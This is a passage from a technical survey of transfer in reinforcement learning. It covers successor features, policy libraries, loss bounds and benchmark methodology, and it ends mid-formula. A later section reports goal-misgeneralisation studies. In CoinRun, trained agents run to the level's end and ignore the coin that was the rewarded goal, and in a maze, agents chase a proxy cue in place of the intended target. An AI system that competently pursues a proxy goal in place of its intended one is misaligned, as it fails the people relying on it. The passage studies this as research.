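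In the corridor example, the first two runs produce one policy that goes left and one that goes right. The only corner is (0.5, 0.5), where both policies have a value of 5 and the ceiling is 10. Training there produces a policy that goes up and then forward, with a value of 6.3. This creates two new corners, (0.63, 0.37) and its mirror image, where the best stored policy has a value of 6.3 and the ceiling is 7.26. Training at these corners produces no new policies, so the algorithm stops after five runs with three policies.

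The last two runs only prove that no policy is missing. A designer willing to accept a loss of 1 could skip them, since the largest remaining difference, 0.96, is the most that could be lost on any task. By comparison, the three training tasks at that point have a coverage radius of 0.35, which gives a distance bound of about 7. For an incomplete set of policies, a theorem by Alegre and colleagues limits GPI's loss to the smaller of two numbers, the largest loss from running the best stored policy and the distance bound at the coverage radius.

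If each training run finds an exactly optimal policy, SFOLS always finishes. The number of runs is at most on the order of the number of policies in the convex coverage set plus the number of corners. If each run instead finds a policy within $\epsilon$ of optimal, the final library is within $\epsilon$ of optimal for every task in $\mathcal{W}$.

Alegre and colleagues compared SFOLS with choosing tasks at random and with a method that trains on the worst-case reward. In Deep Sea Treasure, a submarine in a small grid collects treasure while losing reward as time passes. After three training runs, GPI over the three stored policies reproduced every policy in the convex coverage set. On a simulated arm with four targets, SFOLS solved the problem in five runs, while the other methods came close but did not match it in 15.

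In a four-room grid with three classes of objects, the worst-case method was ahead for the first five runs and then stopped improving. A method by Alver and Precup, which trains one policy per feature with a positive weight on that feature and negative weights on the rest, performed poorly in this grid. Alegre and colleagues think this is because its guarantee doesn't account for discounting. All these results are averages over tasks with non-negative weights, so they reflect the typical loss more than the largest loss, which the theory bounds.

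### Training on the worst-case reward

The worst-case method comes from Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering a set of policies for the worst case reward*. They allow weights of either sign, with length at most 1. At each round, they find the reward on which the best stored policy earns least,

$$\bar{w} = \arg\min_{\|w\|\leq 1}\;\max_i\; \psi^{\pi_i}\cdot w,$$

train a policy for it and add that policy to the library. Finding $\bar{w}$ is a convex optimisation problem, so it costs little compared with training. The process stops when the new policy earns no more on $\bar{w}$ than the stored ones. Zahavy and colleagues prove that the worst-case value rises strictly at every round until then, and that afterwards no single extra policy can raise it. They also prove that one can delete any stored policy that doesn't achieve the highest value on $\bar{w}$ without changing the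 worst-case value, though this may increase the loss on other tasks.

This method picks the task with the lowest return, while SFOLS picks the one with the largest possible loss. These can be very different tasks, because a low return may be the best that any policy can earn. On the corridor task (−1, −1), for example, no policy earns more than 0. A library with only the shuttling policy earns 0 on every task, so its worst-case return is already as high as possible, even though it earns 10 less than the best policy on (1, 0).

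The same limit appears in a theorem by Zahavy and colleagues. They multiply successor features by $1-\gamma$, so if exactly one feature equals 1 at every step and the others are 0, every policy's successor features add up to 1. The reward that gives every feature a weight of $-1/\sqrt{d}$ then has value $-1/\sqrt{d}$ under any policy, so no library can have a better worst case.

The policies nevertheless did well on average in a grid where the agent collected or avoided several kinds of items. Zahavy and colleagues tested each library on 500 random rewards, running the best stored policy for each reward. Their method needed two policies to reach an average value of 0.07, while training on random rewards or on rewards for one feature at a time took four. To reach 0.1, their method needed four policies and the alternatives needed seven and nine, respectively. Zahavy and colleagues were somewhat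 surprised, since they had not designed the method for average performance. The result seems to come from the variety of the policies, because each new worst-case reward tends to differ from the earlier ones.

### Getting more from each policy

GPI can achieve zero loss without a complete convex coverage set. In the corridor example, suppose the library has only the policy for (1, 1), which goes up and then forward. From the start, GPI values "left" at $10w_1$, "right" at $10w_2$ and "up" at $6.3(w_1+w_2)$. These are the optimal values for all non-negative weights, so this one policy gives zero loss on all of them. The two policies for (1, 0) and (0, 1) lose 2.6 on (1, 1). SFOLS doesn't account for this, because it measures each corner by what the stored policies earn on their own, without GPI.

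The saving matters because the convex coverage set often grows exponentially with the number of features, as Alegre, Barreto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard*. They reduce the library by using the option keyboard, which extends GPI with a second learned policy, the meta-policy. In each state, the meta-policy chooses a weight vector, and GPI acts as if those were the task's weights.

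With only the policy for (1, 1) stored, ordinary GPI loses 10 on the task (−1, −1). It assigns values of −10 to "left" and "right" and −12.6 to "up", so it enters a loop. A meta-policy can avoid the loop by choosing (1, 1) at the start, which makes GPI go up, and (−1, −1) in the corridor, which makes it go back. The agent then shuttles between the start and the corridor and loses nothing. The same stored policy can therefore produce all four behaviours.

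The algorithm of Alegre and colleagues starts with one policy, usually for equal weights, and trains a meta-policy to combine the policies it has. It then checks corner weights for tasks that the combination can't solve optimally. If it finds any, it trains a new policy on one of them, removes redundant policies and repeats. Alegre and colleagues prove that the result is optimal for every task with non-negative weights and stores no more policies than the convex coverage set contains. They report that its advantage over GPI-based methods grows with the number of features.

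A smaller library doesn't necessarily mean less training, because the meta-policy also has to be trained. Alegre and colleagues argue that training the meta-policy is often easier than learning from scratch, because a good meta-policy can keep the same weights for many steps. It needs only two weight vectors for a task that requires switching between two stored policies.

### Planning as a substitute for policies

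A model of the environment offers another way to manage with fewer policies. With an exact model and exact values, multi-step GPI, which plans $h$ steps ahead before relying on the stored values, multiplies the distance term by $\gamma^h$. The 10% target then becomes

$$\gamma^h\sin\theta \;\leq\; 0.1.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, planning seven steps ahead widens the permitted angle from 5.7 to 12 degrees, which reduces the minimum number of policies for two features from 32 to 15. At 22 steps, $\gamma^h$ is below 0.1, so a single arbitrary policy with known values is enough. For twelve features, planning seven steps ahead reduces the minimum by a factor of more than 3,000, but it is still about 250 million policies. Each additional planning step also adds computation.

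Alegre and colleagues tested multi-step GPI in three environments, always with policies or networks trained on one feature at a time. In a four-room grid where 10% of moves went in a random direction, performance rose steadily with the planning horizon $h$. Planning two steps ahead with stored values worked as well as planning 20 steps ahead without them. When they added random errors to the successor features, ordinary GPI failed badly at every error level they tried, but multi-step GPI with a long enough horizon performed almost as well as it did without errors.

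The other two environments were the arm with four targets and a robot that pushes a block across a table. In their test tasks, each target had a weight of 1 or −1, so many of the tasks were far from any training task. Multi-step GPI outperformed ordinary GPI in both environments. On the block task, performance dipped slightly at intermediate values of $h$, which Alegre and colleagues attribute to errors in the learned model. They kept the training tasks fixed and didn't test whether an agent that plans can perform as well with fewer policies, though the bound suggests that it can, at least when the model is accurate.

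### Choosing tasks by training progress

Much recent work trains one policy on many tasks, without a library from which to calculate a ceiling. *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026) trains a racing drone on many tracks and chooses them by how the drone's returns are changing, giving less time to tracks where returns have levelled off and adding new ones in their place. Each new track must respect physical limits and allow at least one smooth path through all the gates, and the tracks must vary enough in shape to expose the drone to many kinds of flight. *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling* (2026) also adapts its choice of tasks during training, in simulated walking and manipulation.

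When the drone's return on a track levels off, further practice on that track will probably teach it little, though the plateau may also mean that learning is stuck. The plateau does not limit the loss on a track the drone has never flown. Without a bound on that loss, one has to test the policy on unfamiliar tasks to learn how well it performs on them.

*Learning to Adapt* (2026) trains on a few basic polynomials, then tests on mixtures of them and on higher-degree polynomials outside their span. The mixtures count as "in-distribution", but their coefficients can be anything from −1 to 1 as long as they add up to 1. The mixture with coefficients (1, 1, −1), for example, is 55 degrees from the nearest training task.

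## Measuring how performance falls with distance

Measuring how much return a policy loses on new tasks requires held-out tasks at known distances from the training tasks and an estimate of the best possible return on each.

### A test procedure

1. Choose the distance before running any test. Weights, rewards and dynamics all supply candidates, and if one tries enough of them, one will match the losses by chance.
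2. Hold out tasks at several distances from the training set, some inside its convex hull and some outside. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of the training tasks.
3. Train a reference policy on each held-out task, with as much practice as it needs. Its return stands in for the optimum.
4. Subtract the transferred policy's return from the reference return to get the loss. Do the same on the training tasks.
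5. Plot each task's loss against its distance, with the bound and the greatest possible loss on the same axes.

The second step uses tasks both inside and outside the hull because a task's position relative to the hull doesn't determine how close it is to a training task. In the corridor example, the task (0.5, 0.5) is inside the hull, halfway between the two training tasks, but it is 0.71 from each, and GPI loses 1.3 of a possible 6.3. The task (1, −0.2) is outside the hull but only 0.2 from the training task (1, 0), and GPI loses nothing.

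If the reference policy falls short of the optimum, the measured loss is too small, so a measured loss below the bound doesn't prove the bound's premises true. For rewards in the span of the features, Nemecek and Parr's ceiling is an upper limit on the optimal return, so the true loss lies between the measured loss and the ceiling minus the transferred policy's return. If the transferred policy beats the reference, its return is the better estimate of the optimum.

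Part of the loss may have nothing to do with the new task, because the policy may already do badly on its training tasks. The three-part split that Lobel and Parr use for optimal stored policies can separate the two for any trained policy $\pi$. With $\pi^*$ for the reference policy on the new task $i$, $j$ for the nearest training task and $J$ for expected return,

$$J_i(\pi^*) - J_i(\pi) = \big[J_i(\pi^*) - J_j(\pi^*)\big] + \big[J_j(\pi^*) - J_j(\pi)\big] + \big[J_j(\pi) - J_i(\pi)\big].$$

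The first and third brackets are the changes in each policy's return between the two tasks. The middle bracket can't exceed the trained policy's loss on task $j$. Running both policies on both tasks gives all four returns. For example, take a corridor agent that always goes left, with (1, 0) as the training task and (1, 1) as the new one. The brackets are $12.6 - 6.3 = 6.3$, $6.3 - 10 = -3.7$ and $10 - 10 = 0$, which sum to a loss of 2.6.

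The same four returns give a lower limit on the Lipschitz constant $L$, the smallest number for which no policy's return changes by more than $L$ times the distance between two tasks. The two tasks are at distance 1, so the change in the reference policy's return means that $L$ is at least 6.3. The actual value is 10, because the return of a policy that goes right rises from 0 to 10. Such measurements can only give a lower limit on $L$, but a guarantee needs an upper limit.

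### Common mistakes

Without a reference return for the held-out tasks, a poor policy can look as if it transfers perfectly. *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Jeong, Shin and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated robots to move in some directions and tested them in others. One baseline, Offline PEARL, had an average return of 688 on the humanoid's training directions and 687 on the held-out ones. The paper's own method got 806 on the same held-out directions, so the baseline was at least 119 below the best achievable return there.

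Another mistake is to call interpolation extrapolation. *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of agents on tasks they had not trained on. In a simplified battle game, the training tasks included equal sides of 3, 6 and 10 units. Two of the seven test tasks were interpolation, with equal sides of 4 and 5 units. In the other five, the agents' side was outnumbered, which put those tasks outside the hull of the training tasks. An average over all seven mixes interpolation with extrapolation, so it doesn't measure either ability. In the study's warehouse environment, every test task had at least 16 robots and no training task had more than 8, so the whole test was extrapolation. The grid test of robust successor features, by contrast, was mostly interpolation.

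Averages can also hide the worst task. If the loss is 0 on nine held-out tasks and 10 on the tenth, the mean loss is 1, which is within a bound of 5 even though the tenth task exceeds it. A bound applies to every task, so the plot should show each one. The largest of many noisy measurements is usually too high, so it is worth measuring the loss on the worst task again with new episodes before drawing conclusions from it.

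### Four rooms and a robot arm

Barreto and colleagues trained an agent on 250 tasks in sequence in their four-room environment. Each task had new, randomly drawn object rewards and gave the agent 20,000 steps to learn, after which the agent stored its successor features. Its average return was more than twice that of a method that reuses old policies without successor features, which earned about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning. The advantage was clear from the third task onwards. With GPI switched off, the agent started ahead of the policy-reuse method but eventually performed no better, so the lasting advantage came from combining stored policies.

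The distance to the nearest stored task must have shrunk during the series. With weights drawn at random this way, it is typically about 0.6 after ten tasks and 0.2 after 250. But the number of stored policies also grew, and GPI can benefit from extra policies even when none is for a nearer task. The returns also include what the agent learned during each task. The experiment therefore can't isolate the effect of distance, and Barreto and colleagues don't plot loss against it. Even at a distance of 0.2, the bound on the loss is about 8, in an environment where reaching the goal earns a reward of 1.

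The robot arm experiment comes closer to the procedure above because it has a reference for every target. Barreto and colleagues trained a standard deep Q-network separately on each of the twelve targets, 30 times per target. They rescaled returns so that 0 is the average before this training and 1 is the average after it. One minus an agent's score is therefore its loss relative to a specialist, as a share of what the specialist gained by training. In videos, the specialists moved almost directly to their targets, which suggests that they were nearly optimal.

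The transfer agent trained for 200,000 steps on each of four targets, and its score on the other eight also rose. All the targets are the same weight distance, $\sqrt{2}$, from one another, so the experiment can't show how loss depends on weight distance. The physical distances between targets varied, and they limit the reward distance, so a plot of the eight losses against physical distance would have been a useful test. Barreto and colleagues plotted performance against training time instead.

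### Teams of agents

Hidaoui and colleagues worked with agents that learn offline, from recorded behaviour, without any further contact with the environment. Their networks are sequence models, which choose the agents' actions one after another, with each choice depending on the previous ones. The tasks come from four environments:

- In RWARE, the warehouse, robots fetch goods and deliver them to workstations. A collision ends the episode.
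- In level-based foraging, agents have to cooperate to collect food that is too much for one of them.
- In Connector, each agent draws a path to its own target, and no agent can cross an existing path.
- In SMAX, the battle game, a team fights units under the control of a simple program.

Together they provide 28 training tasks and 34 test tasks. Hidaoui and colleagues divided each return by the best average return of an agent trained online on that task, so their results do have a reference point.

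Their theorem has the same form as the bounds for a single stored policy. If $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}$ is the largest loss on any training task, then

$$\text{loss on the new task} \;\leq\; \varepsilon_{\text{train}} + 2L\,\min_i d(z_i, z),$$

where $z$ is the new task and the $z_i$ are the training tasks. The proof uses the three brackets from the test procedure. Each outer bracket is at most $L$ times the distance, and the middle one is at most $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}$. The theorem assumes that a finite $L$ exists for all policies and all pairs of tasks.

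For the distance, Hidaoui and colleagues suggest

$$d(z_i,z) = \max_{s,a}\left[\,|r_i(s,a)-r(s,a)| + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,m(s,a)\,R_{\max}\right],$$

where $r_i$ and $r$ are the rewards of the two tasks, $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward and $m(s,a)$ is the amount of probability that moves from one next state to another. With this choice, $L$ doesn't need to be estimated from data, because the argument behind the simulation lemma shows that $1/(1-\gamma)$ is large enough. Their discount factor is 0.99, so $L$ is at most 100 and the distance term is $200\,d$. No policy can lose more than $100R_{\max}$, which means that the bound is vacuous once $d$ reaches half of $R_{\max}$.

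The tasks in these environments are much farther apart than that. In Connector, an agent at the edge of a 39-by-39 grid can't move outwards, but an agent at the same position on a 42-by-42 grid can. The same move therefore puts all the probability on a different next state in each grid, so $d$ is at least $99R_{\max}$ and the bound is almost $20{,}000R_{\max}$.

Hidaoui and colleagues warn that the Lipschitz assumption may fail for tasks built by combining discrete parts, where the structure can change abruptly from one task to the next. The effect of such a change depends on how distance is measured. The formula above gives an abrupt change a large distance, so the assumption holds but the bound is useless. A distance based on a simpler description of the tasks may miss the change entirely. For example, moving one shelf can block a warehouse's only aisle without changing the number of shelves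 or robots. If distance is computed from those two numbers, the original and altered warehouses are at distance zero, but a good policy for one may earn nothing in the other, in which case no finite $L$ exists.

Hidaoui and colleagues use a simple description of this kind because they can't compute $d$ directly for their tasks. For example, they describe each warehouse by its numbers of shelves and robots, and each Connector task by its grid size and agent density. They rescale these numbers to the range 0 to 1 and define coverage as 1 minus the distance to the nearest training task. As they added training tasks, both coverage and performance on the test tasks rose in all four environments.

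However, adding a task to a training set can never increase the distance to the nearest one, so the rise in coverage is not evidence for the theorem. Comparing environments is more informative, and there coverage and returns match poorly. Coverage rose steeply in foraging, but returns on the test tasks improved only 1.3-fold, though foraging may have had less room for improvement. In Connector, coverage levelled off early, yet returns improved 2.9-fold. Hidaoui and colleagues show a matching trend within each environment, but they don't estimate $L$ for this distance, so they don't test the size of the bound.

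Training on more tasks still had large measured effects. Compared with training on a single task, it improved test returns 5.4-fold in the warehouse and 3.2-fold in the battle game. These multiples don't measure how much loss remained. In the warehouse, where returns improved most, even the best method trained on all eight tasks scored only 0.62 on the test tasks, a loss of 38% of the reference return.

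More data from the same tasks helped much less. Hidaoui and colleagues increased the warehouse data fivefold, to more than 37 million steps for some tasks. Returns improved on the training tasks but levelled off on the test tasks. Larger networks improved returns on both. In the warehouse, performance rose steadily as networks grew from 116,000 to 6.2 million parameters, while in the other three environments it levelled off at smaller sizes.

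In the theorem, a larger network can help only by reducing $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}$, whereas an additional training task can reduce the distance but may increase $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}$. Adding training tasks had both effects in the warehouse. With a network of fixed size, returns on the training tasks fell as their number grew, while returns on the test tasks rose almost steadily. A plot of test returns alone would not have shown the growing training error, which a larger network can partly remove.

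### PLATO

PLATO, a method from Jeong and colleagues, is for agents that infer their task from examples. An encoder turns a batch of transitions from the task into a code of 20 numbers, and a single policy acts on the state and the code. During ordinary training, the policy only receives codes from the training tasks. A task with parameters outside the training range may produce a code unlike any the policy received in training, however good the encoder is.

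PLATO creates such codes artificially by moving each training code $z$ away from the average code:

$$z^{\text{aug}} = z + \alpha\,\sigma\left(\frac{\ell}{\bar{\ell}}\right)^{2}\hat{n}.$$

Here $\ell$ is the distance of $z$ from the average code, $\bar{\ell}$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of these distances, and $\hat{n}$ is a step of length 1 directly outwards. The constant $\alpha$ sets how far codes move. With $\alpha = 1.5$, $\bar{\ell} = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.2$, a code at distance 1 moves by 0.3 and a code at distance 2 moves by 1.2.

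Ten learned models then predict a few steps of a task with the new code, and the policy trains on these predicted steps as well as on real data. Each predicted step has weight $1/(1+\lambda u)$, where $u$ measures how much the ten models' predictions differ and $\lambda$ is a constant, so steps with larger differences count for less. The value estimates are learned from real data only, because errors in the predicted steps could bias them.

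Jeong and colleagues also prove a bound. For a policy $\pi$, a training task $\theta_0$ and a task $\theta_\star$ outside the training range,

$$|J(\pi;\theta_\star) - J(\pi;\theta_0)| \;\leq\; L_J\, d\big(\phi(\theta_\star),\phi(\theta_0)\big),$$

where $\phi$ gives each task's code and $L_J$ is a Lipschitz constant, which they assume exists. If the new task's code is close to one of the artificial codes, the distance is roughly at most the largest step in the perturbation formula.

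This bound limits the generalisation gap, not the loss, so a uniformly bad policy can satisfy it. The first inequality also holds for a policy never trained on an artificial code, as long as its return is Lipschitz too. Perturbation could tighten the bound by lowering the policy's $L_J$, but Jeong and colleagues never estimate $L_J$, with or without perturbation. Increasing $\alpha$ makes the bound cover more tasks but also increases its value. The evidence that the method works therefore comes from the experiments.

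They tested eight families of simulated robots, with 20 training tasks and 10 held-out tasks in each. In four families the reward changes, and in the other four the robot's mass or the friction of the ground changes. The table gives average returns, with the best of five earlier methods for comparison:

| Family | PLATO, training tasks | PLATO, held-out tasks | Best earlier method, held-out tasks |
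|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, direction | 617 | 139 | 68 |
| Ant, goal | −215 | −472 | −480 |
| Cheetah, velocity | −61 | −179 | −188 |
| Humanoid, direction | 858 | 806 | 687 |
| Hopper, mass | 584 | 508 | 494 |
| Hopper, friction | 526 | 369 | 366 |
| Walker, mass | 507 | 401 | 366 |
| Walker, friction | 682 | 649 | 454 |

PLATO had the highest average on the held-out tasks in every family, though several of the differences were smaller than the variation between training runs. In six families, Jeong and colleagues also tried moving the codes in random directions instead of outwards. This worked better for the humanoid but worse in the other five.

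It is less clear how much the disagreement weight contributes. On the held-out hopper friction tasks, $u$ averaged 0.00088, so at the paper's setting of $\lambda = 5$ the weight is 0.996, almost no discount. But removing the weight lowered returns in all six families tested, so the models may disagree much more on the imagined steps.

These experiments don't show how performance falls with distance, because they compare only two groups of tasks. Each family has a grid of 40 settings. Jeong and colleagues trained on 20 of them and tested on 10 at the extremes. They left out the 10 in between, where they could have measured performance at intermediate distances.

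One experiment measured how often a robot arm reached goals at three distances from the centre of a box. PLATO succeeded on 60% of attempts at the training goals, which were near the centre, and 53% at goals just outside the training region. At the corners of the box, about 1.9 times as far out as the training region extends, no method succeeded more than 10% of the time. Since PLATO already failed 40% of the time on the training goals, distance accounts for only a minority of its 47% failure rate just outside them. At the corners, distance was the main cause of failure.

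### When the distance is the wrong one

Jeong and colleagues compared loss with one kind of distance. For the ant that walks in different directions, they trained a specialist on each of the 30 tasks and measured how far an earlier method, CSRO, fell short of it. The average shortfall was 26% of the specialist's return on the training tasks and 91% on the held-out ones, so the unfamiliar directions added about 65 percentage points of loss.

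But the rank correlation between this loss and the distance of a task's code from the average code was −0.02. The held-out codes were only 8% farther from the average than the training codes, so this distance barely separated the two groups. In the family with different walker masses, the held-out codes were closer to the average than the training codes were.

This result counts only against that particular distance. The bounds use the nearest training task rather than the average one, and the ant's reward for moving is its velocity times a vector in the target direction, so the angle to the nearest training direction is an obvious alternative. By that measure, the training tasks are at distance zero and every held-out task is at least 45 degrees away. The same losses would almost certainly rise with this angle, and calculating it doesn't require a trained encoder.

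Disagreement between the ten models was a better predictor, with a rank correlation of 0.55 over all 30 tasks and 0.77 among the held-out ones. But it can miss tasks that fall in a gap inside the training set. When Jeong and colleagues trained the ant on an outer ring of goals and held out an inner ring, disagreement rose with distance outside the training ring but stayed flat inside it. PLATO pushed its codes outwards, away from the held-out goals, and did about as well on them as CSRO did without any perturbation. Pushing the codes in random directions worked better. The inner goals lie inside the convex hull of the outer ones, so a test that treated everything inside the hull as easy would have missed this case.

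### Loss that comes from the data

Two agents trained on the same tasks, at the same distances from the test tasks, can still lose very different amounts of performance because one had worse data. Hidaoui and colleagues tested this in the warehouse. Their recordings come from agents that were still learning, so they treated recordings from the first two-thirds of the learning period as low-quality data and those from the final third as high-quality data.

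Hidaoui and colleagues tested three training methods, and all three did worst with low-quality data, on both training and test tasks. The tasks were the same whatever the data quality, so distance between tasks can't explain the difference. In the theorem, the effect of poor data is part of $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}$. High-quality data raised returns on the training tasks but only slightly on the test tasks, so a lower training error doesn't guarantee a lower loss on other tasks. Hidaoui and colleagues suggest using mostly high-quality recordings and keeping a few poor ones as negative examples.

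Which method suffers also depends on the data. Behaviour cloning imitates the recorded actions. Conservative Q-learning estimates values but keeps them low for actions that are rare in the recordings, and Oryx estimates values while staying close to the recorded behaviour. These are their average scores on the test tasks, where 1 matches the reference:

| Environment | Oryx | Conservative Q-learning | Behaviour cloning |
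|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Foraging | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Connector | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Battle game | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

Each row compares the methods at the same task distances. In foraging, conservative Q-learning loses 44% of the reference return, while the other two methods lose about 20%. Hidaoui and colleagues think it loses more because foraging is easy, so the recordings mostly show expert play, and conservative Q-learning also needs examples of worse play. The warehouse recordings are the most varied, and it does best there. Hidaoui and colleagues did not test this explanation by varying the quality of the foraging data.

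The order of the training data also affects performance. In the warehouse, Hidaoui and colleagues normally mixed all the training tasks in every batch. When they instead drew each batch from a single random task, using the same tasks and recordings, test performance fell by about 37% on average for the two methods they tried.

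## When the agent is not told that the task has changed

GPI re-evaluates the stored policies with the new task's weights, whether given or estimated. A network that maps observations directly to actions has no such step, because the reward shaped it during training but is not one of its inputs. If the goal moves after training, the network acts as before unless its observations change in a way it learned to respond to.

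### Rewards that agree on the training data

Consider a game in which the player runs right through each level to reach a coin at the far end. One feature equals 1 on picking up the coin, and a second equals 1 on reaching the end. In every training level the two happen together, so the features of each step are either (0, 0) or (1, 1). The true reward $r$ has weights (1, 0). A reward $r'$ for reaching the end would have weights (0, 1). If $d^{\text{train}}$ is the occupancy during training, then

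$$\sum_{s,a} d^{\text{train}}(s,a)\,|r(s,a)-r'(s,a)| = 0, \qquad \max_{s,a}|r(s,a)-r'(s,a)| = 1.$$

In the training levels, the coin is at the end, so a policy that is perfect for reaching one is perfect for reaching the other. If the designer then moves the coin to a side path, a policy that runs to the end earns no reward. The occupancy-weighted bound for rewards outside the span can't be used to predict this loss in advance, because it depends on visits on the new task.

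Successor features alone don't solve this. Any weights $(a, 1-a)$ reproduce all the training rewards exactly, and regression that picks the shortest of these vectors returns (0.5, 0.5). The agent needs either the true weights or at least one reward from a level where the coin and the end are apart.

If the state includes the layout of the level, moving the coin changes only the starting states, not the reward function or the dynamics. The distance between the old and new tasks is therefore zero, and a policy that was optimal in every state would lose nothing. But the trained network is near-optimal only in the states that training reached. Its shortfall on its own task, $\eta_j$, must be measured over all states, including those that training never reached, where it can be as large as the whole return.

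### CoinRun

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran this experiment in CoinRun, a two-dimensional game with enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 for getting the coin. They trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, and then tested it with the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the hazards and ran to the end, generally ignoring the coin.

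Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a different goal from the one training rewarded. An agent that dies or gets stuck has a capability failure instead. Langosco and colleagues consider goal misgeneralisation potentially more dangerous, because a competent agent can reach worse states than an incompetent one.

They also varied how often the coin appeared in a random place during training. Placing it randomly in only 2% of levels greatly reduced the failures, and doing so in more levels reduced them further. Even when the coin was never placed randomly in training, the agent missed it somewhat less often than an agent that could not see it would have.

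The network had one output for choosing actions and another for estimating values. The value estimates were high at the end of a level whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there and kept going right, even though its value estimate was highest just before the wall. So the two outputs had learned different goals, neither of which was to reach the coin.

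In a related maze experiment, training rewarded the agent for reaching a yellow line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time. The training rewards are consistent with either choice, since the target in training was always both yellow and a line.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the CoinRun experiment with training coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level. The agent then handled coins placed anywhere in the level. A more likely explanation than the modest reduction in distance is that the coin was no longer always at the end wall, so running to the end did not always earn the reward. A coin in the middle of the level was still about 0.3 of a level from the nearest training coin, compared with half a level in the original design. A little variety is not always enough, however. In a maze where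 Langosco and colleagues placed cheese near the upper right corner, the agent kept using location as a guide until the region containing the cheese was quite large.

### How rare the exceptions can be

An agent can earn a good average return in training while pursuing the wrong goal if the levels that would expose the error are rare. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) work out how rare they must be. They call a level distinguishing if some policy optimal for a proxy goal, such as reaching the end, loses more than $C$ under the true goal. In non-distinguishing levels, every policy optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal.

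Let returns lie between 0 and 1, and let a fraction $\alpha$ of training levels and $\beta$ of deployment levels be distinguishing. Suppose training finds some policy whose average return is within $\epsilon$ of the best. If $\alpha \leq \epsilon$, that policy may pursue the proxy perfectly and lose more than $\beta C$ in deployment. Training can find such a policy because it loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$. The theorem proves that this outcome is possible but does not show that it is likely.

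Their remedy is to minimise the largest expected loss over all levels instead of the average. The policy observes which level it is in, so some policy has zero loss on every level. Any policy within $\epsilon$ of that optimum loses at most $\epsilon$ on each level, and therefore on any mixture of them. This bound covers only levels in the space the designer specified.

The experiments tested the idea in three kinds of grid maze. The share of training levels that distinguished the intended goal from the proxy ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with further tests at 0% and 100%. Ordinary training on randomly drawn levels produced agents that followed the proxy until the share reached about 10% in two of the mazes and 1% in the third. The alternative method stored levels on which the agent's estimated loss was high and trained the agent on those. In the maze with cheese in a corner, all versions of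 this method worked at 1%. The strongest version, which also edited levels and was given the best possible return on each, worked in all three mazes at every nonzero share tested.

When the best possible return is unknown, the method has to estimate it from what the agent has already achieved. In a maze where agents collect keys to open chests, this made the level-editing version worse than ordinary training. The agent rarely did well by chance on the distinguishing levels, so the method underestimated its loss there. The method also requires correct rewards in rare levels and the ability to train on them.

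*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concerns agents that propose their own targets and estimate whether they can reach them. It argues that better estimates should reduce both capability failures and goal misgeneralisation, because the agent will favour fewer bad targets. In CoinRun, though, the agent can reach the end of the level, so a reachability check would not reject that target.

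### A bound for unfamiliar surroundings

*Learning Domain Invariant Representations in Goal-conditioned Block MDPs* (Han, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) studies an agent that knows its goal but is placed in an unfamiliar environment. The environments share their states, actions and goals but look different, as when a robot arm works in front of a new background. Each observation belongs to exactly one underlying state.

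Let $J^t(\pi)$ be the discounted share of time that policy $\pi$ spends at its goal in the target environment $t$, and let $\pi_G$ be an optimal policy that ignores the background. In informal terms, their bound for $N$ training environments is

$$J^t(\pi_G)-J^t(\pi) \;\leq\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\epsilon_i(\pi,\pi_G) + \lambda + \delta_{\text{train}} + D_t.$$

The first term is the average difference between the two policies' action probabilities in the training environments. $\lambda$ measures how closely the best policy the network can represent matches $\pi_G$, in training and in the target. The discrepancy between two distributions of observations and goals is the most that the disagreement between two policies can change from one distribution to the other. $\delta_{\text{train}}$ is the largest discrepancy between any two training environments, and $D_t$ is the discrepancy between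 the target and the closest of a set of distributions determined by the training environments.

This informal version needs an extra factor for the horizon. Suppose an agent should stay at its goal but leaves it for good with probability 0.1 at each step. If the training and target environments are identical and the network can represent only this policy and $\pi_G$, the right-hand side is 0.1. But with $\gamma = 0.9$, the score falls from 1 to 0.53.

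To reduce the bound, Han and colleagues train an encoder to give each state the same code against every training background and to give different states different codes. They get matching states by repeating the same actions in each environment. A perfect encoder removes $\delta_{\text{train}}$. In a simulated door-opening task with three training environments, the average error in the door's angle on unseen backgrounds was 0.106, compared with 0.194 for the underlying method. An agent trained in a single environment reached 0.057 there.

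The bound allows for a new background but assumes that the agent receives the right goal. Even an encoder that ignores the background perfectly would not make the CoinRun agent pursue the coin.

### Fewer abstract states

An agent that sees only part of its situation has to act on its history of observations and actions. Mustakim and Lehnert (2026), in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that it sorts these histories into a finite number of abstract states and plans with those. Training and test differ only in where the agent starts. They prove that the loss on the test task is at most

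$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{d}\Big(\underbrace{\|e_r\|_d+\tfrac{\gamma}{2}V_{\max}\|e_p\|_d}_{\text{approximation}}+\underbrace{\|e_r'\|_d+\tfrac{\gamma}{2}V_{\max}\|e_p'\|_d}_{\text{estimation}}\Big).$$

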